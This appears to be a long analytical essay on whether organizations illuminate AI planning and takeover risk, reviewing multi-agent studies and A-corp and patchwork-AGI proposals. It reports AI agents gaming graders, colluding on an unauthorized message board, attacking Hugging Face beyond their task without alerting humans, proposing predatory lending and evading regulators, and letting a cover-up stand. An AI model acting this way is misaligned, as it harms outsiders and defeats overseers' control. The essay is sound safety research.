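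Outsiders often fail to stop mass killings. *How very massive atrocities end* covers all 43 cases since 1945 in which a government or another armed group killed at least 50,000 civilians. In 37 percent of them, the killers finished what they had set out to do. In 26 percent, others drove them from power by force, and in the other 37 percent they changed strategy. The Early Warning Project's *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings Through 2023* counts 21 mass killings under way at the end of 2023, the most in two decades. Eight states and ten other armed groups were committing them.

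States have also risked killing far more people than this. The US Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1979 that a large Soviet nuclear attack on military and economic targets would kill between 70 and 160 million Americans. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), by the London research institute Chatham House, describes 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when somebody came close to using nuclear weapons. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after detecting sunlight reflected off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles.

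These close calls show that a powerful planner can be very dangerous even if it isn't trying to take over the world. Two governments had planned and built arsenals for good strategic reasons of their own, and a mistake could then have killed hundreds of millions of people. Most of the close calls came from confusion or faulty equipment, and neither side in 1983 was trying to start a war, so they don't show that states tend to seek world domination.

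The record of states is thus much worse than Grace's comparison with corporations suggests, but no government has ever ruled everyone, and none has lasted forever. Rival states and rebellious subjects have always set some limit. It is hard to say how much comfort to take from this, partly because humanity owes some of its survival to luck. If a nuclear war had killed everybody, nobody would be around to study the record, so the surviving record makes the past look safer than it was.

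### Fifty years of cigarettes

Some people draw the opposite lesson from companies, arguing that if governments can't stop firms from doing harm that everyone understands, they will do worse with AI. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be even harder to regulate than earlier new technologies, whose regulation they describe as "far from universally successful".

The American cigarette industry is a well-documented case. By 1953, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. That December, the heads of the leading cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to a public relations firm. A few weeks later, they told readers of more than 400 newspapers that there was no proof that cigarettes caused the disease, and promised to pay for research. An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". In 1994,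 the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. A federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for half a century.

This is a problem for Hanson's view of competition. The tobacco companies competed over brands but cooperated in hiding the danger of smoking. A firm that told the truth about its rivals' cigarettes might have won customers, but it would also have frightened customers away from its own. AI systems that compete for customers could likewise cooperate against people where the systems' interests coincide.

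Regulation eventually constrained the tobacco companies. Congress required warnings on cigarette packs from 1966 and banned broadcast advertising from 1971. In 1998, the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and in 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco products. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with about 12 percent in 2022. Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed 17.7 million Americans since 1964 and that tobacco control had prevented another 8 million early deaths, or roughly three in ten of those that would otherwise have happened.

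Society could survive such a slow response from the government because cigarettes kill people one at a time and don't stop the courts from working. Smokers' families could sue, researchers could keep publishing, and voters could change their minds. An AI system that disempowered people would take away these ways of correcting mistakes.

On the other hand, the cigarette companies lied and lobbied for decades but never tried to overthrow the government that taxed them, and they paid when they lost in court. It may be much easier to stop a company from seizing power than from selling a deadly product, because a seizure of power threatens everyone who already has power, including other companies.

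### How much a peaceful record should reassure us

An invented calculation can show what the disagreement turns on. Let H be the hypothesis that very capable, goal-directed systems tend to disempower people unless something restrains them. Suppose we give H a probability of 0.5 before looking at the record of organizations, and let E be the fact that no organization has permanently disempowered humanity. If H is false, we assume that E was certain to happen. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, then gives

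P(H | E) = 0.5 × P(E | H) / (0.5 × P(E | H) + 0.5 × 1)

The unknown is P(E | H), the chance of a peaceful record if organizations have this tendency. If rivals, courts and voters restrain organizations well enough that the record was 90 percent likely even if H is true, the probability of H falls only from 0.5 to 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47. If the restraints are weak and the record was only 20 percent likely under H, it falls to 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17.

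So someone who believes that society restrains companies well should learn little about H from their good behavior. Someone who thinks companies are out of control should find the record more reassuring, because on that view companies could have taken over but haven't. People who cite cigarettes as a reason to fear AI seldom notice this. They can answer that the restraints on selling harmful products are weak while those on seizing power are strong, but then they should expect the strong restraints to have some effect on AI too, or explain why they won't.

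Jenner and Treutlein's reply fits into the same calculation. If organizations are too weak to overpower humanity, the record would have been peaceful whatever their goals, so P(E | H) is close to 1 and the probability of H stays close to 0.5. The same is true if organizations have been peaceful because their members would refuse to help destroy the world they live in. Any explanation that makes the peaceful record unsurprising also makes it poor evidence that AI is safe.

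The risk from AI also depends on whether the restraints on AI systems would fail. Suppose, very roughly, that these systems disempower people if H is true and the restraints fail.

| Chance of a peaceful record if H is true | Probability of H afterward | Risk if restraints on AI have a 10% chance of failing | Risk if they have an 80% chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
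| 20% | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

In the top row, the risk is eight times as high when the restraints probably fail as when they probably hold. That row is compatible with both Hanson's optimism and Carlsmith's worry, so they could agree about why companies behave well and still reach very different conclusions about AI.

### Restraints that might hold for AI

Competition works as Hanson describes only if AI systems fail separately. Imagine a thousand firms run by AI, each with a 1 percent chance of a coup every year. If the coups are independent, about ten firms suffer one in a typical year and the other 990 can help repair the damage. If all the firms use copies of one AI system that fail together, most years pass without a coup, but there is about a 40 percent chance that all thousand will have one at once within fifty years. The average number of coups per year is ten in both cases, so a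 record of average losses would not reveal the difference. Regulators could learn more by finding out how many firms depend on the same system.

Hanson would also extend liability law, and perhaps require AI developers to carry insurance, where their failures could hurt outsiders. This seems sensible for accidents that an insurer could pay for. The insurer would have a financial reason to inspect a developer's safety measures, and some of the faults it finds might lead to worse harm than the accidents it covers. But no insurer could pay for the loss of human control over the world, and nobody could collect if it happened. Even for nuclear power plants, which Hanson mentions among the risks to bystanders, American law limits what operators have to pay, because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents in full.

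Courts can restrain an AI system only while someone can enforce their judgments against it. People could keep this ability for a long time if AI systems gained power slowly and people still controlled the police, armies and data centers. If governments handed enforcement to AI systems, the law would protect people only as long as those systems followed it.

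## Organizations made of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as sending emails or writing code. Developers increasingly give one job to several agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI organization" for a group of agents that have different roles, communicate and work toward a common goal. Most safety research tests one model at a time, so it could miss cases where a group does things that each member would refuse to do alone.

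### A consultancy and a software team

Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, built two kinds of AI organization. The agents in each ran on the same model but had different instructions.

The first was a consultancy with managers, specialists such as a cost analyst, and interns who did single jobs such as searching the web. They emailed one another in rounds, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The consultancy received ten requests from imaginary clients, each modeled on a large enforcement action by a different US federal agency. In one, a regional bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. This request was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which agreed in 2011 to pay $335 million over claims of lending discrimination.

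A language model graded every proposal for business value and ethics. The business score used six criteria from consulting competitions, including innovation, practicality and cost savings. The ethics score used eight criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, such as avoiding discrimination and respecting people's dignity. The grader gave marks from 1 to 7, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A high ethics score therefore means a proposal fits Anthropic's published standards, which is narrower than being ethical.

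The second organization was a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents who approved one another's code. It had two tasks:

- Choose 50 news articles that will get as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tend to attract more views than true ones.
- Decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging her.

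These tasks needed no grader because the researchers ran the finished code on new data and counted the views and false articles, or the costs and missed cases of sepsis.

For comparison, a single agent did every job alone. In the consultancy tasks, it also received the list of roles and instructions to imagine the staff's discussion before writing its proposal. The researchers ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

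### The lending proposal

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations averaged higher business scores and lower ethics scores than the single agent across the twelve tasks. One of the largest differences was in the lending task. The single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the organization scored 0.8 and 0.35, according to Shen and colleagues' summary of the study.

The single agent identified targeting the bank's most profitable customers as predatory lending, refused to do it, and instead proposed programs to improve customers' financial health. The organization proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes and selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. It also planned to avoid close scrutiny from regulators by emphasizing that the loans gave more people access to credit.

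A refusal gets a perfect ethics score and a very low business score, and single agents refused more often. But refusals explain only part of the difference. On the original seven-point scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Without refusals, they still scored 2.27 points higher, about 78 percent of the full difference.

People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from organizations also scored the organizations lower on ethics, giving them an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. The language model's averages were 0.42 and 0.85. The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, and their scores correlated only moderately with the model's (0.57).

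The business scores are harder to interpret. An agent that declines to exploit poor borrowers will score badly on how well it answered the bank's request, even if it is good at business. Some of the organizations' advantage therefore probably comes from being more willing to carry out such requests.

### Split tasks and ignored objections

One explanation Shen and colleagues offer is that dividing a task also divides the thinking about its ethics. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised concerns, but agents with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, did their part without asking what it was for. In the news task, 30 of the 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a rule against sensational headlines. The software teams mostly used a language model alone, because nobody had written the safeguards into the smaller assignments.

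The other explanation is that objections didn't get through. Agents in the consultancy ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to them, so the director heard mainly from agents who had gone along with the request. In the software team, one agent wrote a test that favored misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced system itself, but it deferred and approved the test without mentioning the conflict. Simple review steps did not eliminate the gap.

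The communication director wrote the lending proposal, so at least one agent saw the whole plan and went ahead. It would therefore be an exaggeration to say that the organization did what no member would do. But the same model refused when it had only the client's request and complied when it also had many contributions from its colleagues, rather like a planning office that doesn't feel entitled to overrule the sales forecast.

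### Where the gap shrinks

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how much higher or lower the organizations scored than single agents running on the same model.

| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business gap, Opus 4.1 | Business gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News articles | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
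| Sepsis | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the gap between single agents and teams nearly disappears. In the news task, Opus 4.5 recommended fewer false articles than Opus 4.1 did, but single agents and teams improved equally, so the gap remained. Better training of individual models can make groups behave better, but developers can't rely on this. Averages can also hide rare failures. Even with Opus 4.5, the consultancy sometimes wrote proposals with very low ethics scores in two scenarios, one about a Detroit auto plant and one about influencing opinion during an election.

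Claude Sonnet 4 showed large ethics gaps like those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, so its organizations had less room to score lower. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, and its organizations were usually less effective than a single agent. Since OpenAI doesn't train its models on Anthropic's constitution, the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's published rules, and again found differences in only some scenarios.

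The organization's structure mattered surprisingly little. The researchers tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with between 3 and 16 agents, some with strict hierarchies and others with none. The main influence on how ethically the consultancy behaved was the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics. This suggests that changing the structure may not do much to fix the problem, although the study tested only a few kinds of structure.

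### Scenarios that didn't work

It can be hard to get a group of agents to misbehave at all. Rohit Krishnan's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes several failed attempts. He simulated a company called Helios Field Services, in which five agents ran operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and risk.

In some scenarios the agents could have covered up the cause of a problem, but they recognized the temptation and stayed cautious. In another they could have played down how serious an incident was, but the evidence was too clear. Some early versions accidentally coached the agents by telling them to read carefully and correct outdated explanations. Giving all the agents a shared document also spoiled several attempts, because they then behaved like people editing one note.

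The scenario that worked involved an outage at an important customer, a medical company. Under Helios's contract, the customer was due a credit and a review if the outage passed a time limit. Each agent described the cause in terms that suited its own job, and the next agent shortened the description further. Finance mentioned the timing of a release but not the decision that had held it up, and engineering then wrote about the order of the releases without mentioning a hold. By the sixth round, the official record no longer contained the cause. The billing system showed that the clock had stopped, although the outage had continued past the limit.

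In the fifth round, all five agents received proof of what had happened, but they repeated their earlier account in five more reports. A single agent with the same information didn't make this mistake.

Krishnan had to search for a scenario in which the group failed, so his result shows that such failures can happen, not that they are common. If a shared document was enough to keep the agents honest in the scenarios where the group did not fail, companies may have a cheap way to prevent some of these errors. Shen and colleagues designed their tasks so that profit and ethics would conflict, so to some extent their results also show only that failures can happen. Profit and ethics may conflict less often in ordinary work, which would give an organization fewer occasions to go wrong.

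### Preferences that change with group size

Krishnan used five agents and Shen and colleagues at most 16, but companies may soon run thousands together. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how size matters in a much simpler setting, the naming game:

1. The program picks two agents at random from the group.
2. Each chooses one of two words, such as "her" or "his", without seeing the other's choice.
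3. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ.
4. Both see what the other chose. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and uses them when it next has to choose.

Most groups end up using a single word, even though no agent has an incentive to make the whole group agree. To simulate very large groups with little computation, the researchers recorded how likely each language model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then sampled choices from those probabilities.

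The word a group settled on often didn't match what its members preferred at the start. Groups sometimes strengthened a mild preference or developed one when their members had none, and they could also reverse one. Agents running on Llama 3.1 initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but in groups of six or more they tended to settle on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups running on either of two models settled on "her" and groups running on either of two others settled on "his", although individual agents on all four models had nearly the same initial preferences.

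A reversal is possible because an agent's first choice doesn't show how it will react to later experience. An agent might favor one word at first but switch to the other more readily after a mismatch. Over thousands of encounters, that readiness to switch could matter more than the starting preference.

Larger groups were also more predictable, because in a small group a few lucky matches early on can decide the outcome. Coin tosses are a rough analogy. If a coin lands heads 52 percent of the time, the chance of getting mostly heads is only about 55 percent in 11 tosses, but it is almost 100 percent in 10,001. The size at which the group's choice became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A few large groups never agreed.

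Flint and colleagues call these mismatches "misalignment", meaning only that the group's choice differs from its members' preferences, not that it harms anyone. Nothing in the game resembles a plan either, since the group's choice emerges from many individual ones. Still, someone who tested the Llama agents one at a time, or in groups of four, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about a group of a hundred.

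### When a team beats one agent

Developers have less reason to build AI organizations if one good agent does as well. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 260 combinations of task, model and agent arrangement, covering six benchmarks, three families of language model and five arrangements. Each comparison kept the instructions, tools and computing budget the same.

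The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did alone. Once a single agent performed above a certain level, adding more was unlikely to improve the result. If one agent already completes nine tasks in ten, other agents can help complete at most one more and may spoil some of the nine. When Kim and colleagues checked the threshold on two benchmarks of programming and computer work, it correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94 percent of cases. They recommend it as a practical rule but don't claim that it holds everywhere. Their full statistical model identified the best arrangement in 87 percent of new cases but explained only about 37 percent of the variation in results, so it is better at choosing between arrangements than at predicting how much the choice will matter.

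As models improve, more jobs may go to single agents. With a fixed computing budget, ten agents have to share what one agent would otherwise have to itself, but a business in a hurry might pay ten times as much to have all ten work at once. Agents may also form groups without being asked to.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve secret data by exploiting a specified weakness in a program. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken in the specified way, so many agents had an impossible task.

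METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

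An agent that had concluded its task was impossible started the board on July 8 by asking for help. More than 50 others joined within a few hours. According to Greenblatt's 2026 summary of the investigation, the agents took four hours to find a way to get the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers. Instead they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to find clues. Nearly all of them ran on one of two models, which may be why so many accepted the same mistaken belief.

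METR studied only agents that had used the board, so its figures don't show how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. Many had been looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. But METR thinks the group did things that even a long-running agent probably couldn't have done alone. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its work, so it can't see how the scorer treats that work. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn from what happened.

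The group also affected what agents were willing to do. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but very few held back. One decided to continue after noting that its task was impossible and that it had "peers doing it". The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. But when one agent asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to get access to some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent seems to have obeyed.

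### Who held the plan

METR's account suggests that no agent had the whole attack in mind from start to finish, though METR didn't set out to answer that question. The agent that started the board also began the search for a way into Hugging Face. A second agent found one, and others took over the coordination as the attack grew. The investigators identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators, some of which divided the work into what the agents called "lanes".

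The board's busiest organizer had a much smaller part in the attack than its overall activity would suggest. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. But most of that work concerned ways to deceive the scorer. It gave out some assignments during the attack but seems to have stopped when they produced no results.

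Most agents joined because of what they hoped to find, not because someone ordered them to. METR analyzed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Many had several motives, but 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labor. News of an early success brought in hundreds of others within hours.

The attack counts as planning by the foresight test, because the group changed course based on the results it expected. It had no single planner and grew out of many separate plans, as the East India Company's conquests did. Unlike in the imaginary relief agency, the pieces of the overall plan were on a board that every participant could read. An agent could have put much of the plan together from the board, though it would have had to read a great many messages.

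The investigators had only six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. METR warns that these agents may have exaggerated how well coordinated the attackers were. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

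The incident is also weak evidence about AI products in ordinary use. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models were operating under reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have recognized the incident as unsafe. This may be true, but the models communicated in ways that OpenAI had tried to prevent, so a developer can't assume that agents intended to be separate will stay separate.

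### Companies run by AI agents

The agents on the message board had trouble telling who was who. They chose their own names, and one accidentally impersonated another. Some then began to sign their messages with digital keys, which let others check that two messages came from the same sender. By July 13, at least 19 agents had published keys and signed a total of 429 messages, though at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

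Courts may soon face a similar problem. Salib and Goldstein, who want AI systems to be able to own property, have worked with the law professor Yonathan Arbel on what would count as the owner. In *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026), they imagine a man in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest say they followed his instructions. It isn't clear which agent was responsible, or even how many there were.

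Arbel and colleagues think holding humans responsible won't be enough when agents make decisions that no human reviews. They also want the law to influence the agents directly, so that harmful conduct sets back whatever goals they have. That works only if the penalty reaches the right agents. Suppose some agents could gain $1 million by breaking the law and would have to pay $5 million if a court held them responsible. With a 30 percent chance of being held responsible, their expected payment is $1.5 million, which is more than they would gain. If confusion about their identity cuts the chance to 10 percent, the expected payment falls to $500,000, and they could expect to profit from breaking the law.

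Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". It would work as follows.

1. Identifiable people own the A-corp, which can hold property, make contracts and appear in court.
2. The owners give a digital certificate to an AI manager. The law treats an action as the A-corp's own only if it carries this certificate.
3. The manager can give other agents limited permissions, such as the right to spend up to a certain amount.
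4. If the A-corp causes harm, it pays damages out of its own property. Its owners may also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

This resembles French's account of how a purchasing manager's order becomes her company's act, with the certificate serving some of the functions of the organization chart. But a certificate shows only who had permission to act, not whether the agents in an A-corp want the same things. A penalty also won't deter an agent that doesn't care what happens to the A-corp's property.

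Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop stable goals for two reasons. The first is that managers would have an incentive to test their subordinates and check their work. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and it would hold them through its A-corp. A manager could lose everything if it gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals.

The second is selection. Some managers will choose badly, and their A-corps will waste money, lose customers and eventually be unable to pay for the computers they run on. Suppose half of new A-corps are careful about permissions and half are careless, and each year 2 percent of the careful ones and 20 percent of the careless ones fail. Careful A-corps then last 50 years on average, and careless ones last 5. If new A-corps keep appearing at a steady rate, about 91 percent of those in business will eventually be careful,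 even if no manager learns anything.

The argument seems strongest for the claim that surviving A-corps will be well organized. It is weaker for the claim that they will keep the goals their owners gave them, because selection favors any goal that helps a company hold on to its resources. The March of Dimes survived by changing its purpose, and an A-corp might do the same. Selection would also favor A-corps that hide the harm they do, if hiding it costs less than preventing it. And selection removes companies only after they fail, so one careless A-corp could do great damage before it went out of business.

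One explanation of why human corporations have been fairly safe is that they don't pursue any single goal consistently. Arbel and colleagues, however, want groups of AI agents to become more consistent so that the law can deter them. This could well be an improvement for harms that a court can detect and an A-corp can pay for, but a group that pursues one goal consistently would also be better at pursuing a harmful one.

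## Whether a test applied to one system misses distributed agency

An inspector who tested OpenAI's agents one at a time could not have seen about 700 of them attack Hugging Face together. Whether this counts against the planning criterion depends on what Carlsmith means by a system.

### What Carlsmith's definition includes

Carlsmith allows that many simple interacting systems could make up one planner, even if none of them plans on its own. They could also jointly have the advanced capabilities he worries about, if together they can do nearly all of a task such as scientific research without people. He is partly answering Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that advanced AI would more likely consist of many specialized services than of one agent. Carlsmith grants that specialized systems may have little need to plan individually, but leaves open how much planning they might do in combination.

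He also warns that finding simple steps inside a system doesn't rule out planning, because all complex thinking consists of many such steps. Pulling a hand off a hot stove is a reflex, while booking a trip is a plan, even though it too is made up of simple steps.

Carlsmith discusses human organizations mainly in two footnotes. In one, he counts nations, corporations and even parent-teacher organizations as "human" if people make up a central part of them, and adds that this doesn't make them harmless. In the other, he accepts that the most powerful human actors have been groups. He thinks human abilities limit these groups and human values guide them in ways that wouldn't apply to a corporation without people. But he concedes that his warning about building agents more intelligent than people may be misleading if groups matter more than individuals.

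These passages answer some objections from organizations better than others:

- A corporation can plan even if no executive holds the whole plan. Carlsmith's definition already allows for this.
- Corporations plan, and they haven't taken over. Calling them human doesn't explain why, so his answer has to rest on the claim about human abilities and values.
- People and AI systems may share the work. If a firm has ten human directors and ten thousand AI agents, it isn't clear whether people are still a central part of it.
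- Something may gain power without a plan. Carlsmith's definition doesn't cover this case, but he says from the start that he is examining only one kind of worry about AI. An unplanned catastrophe would show that his argument covers only part of the risk, not that the argument is wrong.

Carlsmith's definition allows a group to be a planner but doesn't specify which groups an inspector should examine. The 1,200 agents on the message board could form 719,400 pairs and far more groups of three or more, so nobody could test them all. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on economies of AI agents, describes a gap between verifying that each agent is safe and assuring that the whole system is. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) likewise puts failures in agents' interactions and failures in governance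 under separate headings.

### Three readings of the criterion

People who argue about the planning criterion may have any of three tests in mind:

- Module: a dangerous AI system has a part, inside a single model, that does the planning.
- Whole system: a dangerous system chooses its actions for their expected results, whatever its parts are.
- Any process: whatever gains power over people is dangerous, whether or not anything plans it.

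The table applies each test to five kinds of institution. Where the members are people, the module test becomes a test of whether one person or office holds the plan.

| | Module | Whole system | Any process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation | Sometimes. A founder may hold the plan, but often several departments each hold a piece | Usually passes, because it chooses among investments by their expected returns | Passes. Ambition, staff incentives and selection can all enlarge it |
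| Bureaucracy | Sometimes. A planning office may exist, but much of the work follows old rules | Passes where it acts on forecasts, and fails where it only applies rules | Passes if laws and habits make it hard to correct |
| Market | Fails. Traders plan only their own affairs | Mostly fails, because it has no stable objective and nothing represents its own power | Passes if people come to depend on it and can't change it |
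| AI organization | Uncertain. Each agent may plan only its own task | Passes if the group changes course when its expectations change | Passes if it gathers money or computing power |
| Mixed human and AI institution | May fail if people do the planning and AI only carries it out | Passes if people and AI together choose actions for their results | Passes if each transfer of work to AI reduces people's control |

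Carlsmith's definition fits the whole-system test. The module test is too narrow because it would miss a plan that several agents had divided among themselves. The any-process test is too broad, since almost every large institution passes it.

### Where one system ends

An inspector applying the whole-system test has to decide what belongs to the system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting something by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Carlsmith's standard is similar, and it suggests drawing the boundary wherever this kind of prediction works best.

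Drawing a boundary around several actors and treating them as one agent can help predict their behavior even when they aren't really one agent. For example, two gas stations on opposite sides of a road might both keep prices high because each owner, without ever talking to the other, has learned that cutting prices starts a price war. A driver could predict the prices quite well by imagining a single owner with a monopoly. But if a flood closed one side of the road, a single owner would move the stranded fuel across, and the rivals would not. A boundary that helps predict only one kind of behavior is therefore weak evidence of an agent.

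*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test instead. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

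Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way from the one it chose. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30.

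Suppose the experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times in ten and let the mouse learn this. If it starts to choose left, its way of choosing depends on where the cheese is, which is evidence that it is an agent and wants the cheese. They could also leave the cheese mostly on the right and make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time. If it wants the cheese, it should then set off to the left to end up on the right.

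The test's result depends on whether the system includes the process that made it. If someone converted a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would not adapt. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. For the same reason, they usually don't count an AI model as an agent once its training has finished, but they do count the training process as one. A benefits office that applies a thirty-year-old rule resembles the thermostat, but the office and the legislature together may be an agent.

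This definition is more permissive than the foresight test, because the mouse may learn about the change by trial and error. A population of firms might therefore count as an agent if bankruptcies kept removing the firms whose methods no longer worked. An inspector who wants to know whether a system can anticipate events would still need the foresight test.

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who replied to Grace's argument about corporations, define goal-directedness by results alone. A system is goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved. They apply this definition to AI and people together, so a program that only suggests plans and the people who carry them out can form one goal-directed system. This helps with cases of misuse, such as an intelligence agency directing a very capable hacking program that makes no plans of its own. The program would have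 only one of Carlsmith's three properties, but the agency and the program together would have all three.

A definition based only on results also covers forest fires, because they burn down forests fairly reliably. Jenner and Treutlein base their predictions on the difficulty of the objective. If nobody currently knows how to do something, a system that does it reliably has to find unfamiliar methods, and they think most of these methods would include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

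### Two parts that look harmless

One of Kenton and colleagues' examples shows how an analyst can miss a system's aim by looking at the wrong part. Engineers sometimes build a learning system from a critic, which forecasts the reward for each possible action, and an actor, which chooses an action on the critic's advice. In the simple version that Kenton and colleagues analyze, the actor aims only to follow the advice and the critic aims only to forecast accurately.

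Kenton and colleagues say the two components together try to influence their surroundings, so an analyst who treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system doesn't. A less detailed model that treats both components as one agent avoids this mistake. An analyst who kept them separate would need a new way to describe incentives that several agents have jointly.

A company could work in much the same way. Suppose its forecaster gets a bonus for accuracy, and its manager always approves the project with the highest forecast profit. Neither of them has to be greedy for the company to pursue profit single-mindedly.

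Kenton and colleagues' method lets the analyst decide how much detail to include, and that decision can affect which agents the method finds. The method also makes a known error when two agents share a goal. In one example, a person and a robot share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, and the method assigns all their decisions to one agent. This would be a serious mistake in a dispute over which of them caused an accident. It may be harmless for an inspector looking for distributed planning, because the method would also identify the imaginary relief agency's depots as one agent, which is roughly how they behave.

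These ideas suggest a way to look for a distributed planner.

1. Start with an outcome that would matter, such as access to another company's computers.
2. Change what some members of a group believe about how to achieve it, and see which other members adjust.
3. Draw a provisional boundary around those that adjust together, including any people.
4. Check whether treating them as one agent predicts more than treating them separately does.

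Developers could do this fairly easily in a simulation, but it would be much harder in a working company because nobody can rerun the past year with different beliefs.

### General intelligence in pieces

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind apply this concern to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task people routinely do. They think AGI could first appear in a group of agents that each fall short of it, and they call such a group a "patchwork AGI".

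In their example, one agent takes on a financial report that none of the agents could produce alone. It asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to run the calculations, then writes the summary itself. Over time, a network of such agents might cover every kind of task. The agents could work together like employees of a firm or buy one another's services in a market.

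Tomašev and colleagues expect many specialized agents partly because the most capable models cost too much for most jobs. A better program for assigning tasks could then make the whole network suddenly more capable, even if none of the agents had changed, and people might not notice right away. But Kim and colleagues found that teams help less as single agents improve, which gives some reason to think that one system will become that capable before a network does.

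Tomašev and colleagues apply a different test from Carlsmith's to institutions that include people. Their test is who sets the objectives, not whether people are central to the institution. They still call the whole a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if AI agents set the objectives and coordinate the work while people do only narrow jobs. This seems a better guide to danger. A delivery company whose strategy came entirely from AI agents might employ thousands of human drivers, but a driver who sees only today's addresses can't object to the strategy.

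They would watch for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members could, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They would also confine agents to a controlled market with four layers of protection:

- Market rules would link each agent to a legal owner, charge for harmful side effects, and pause activity when it rose dangerously fast.
- Each agent would have to meet safety standards before it could trade.
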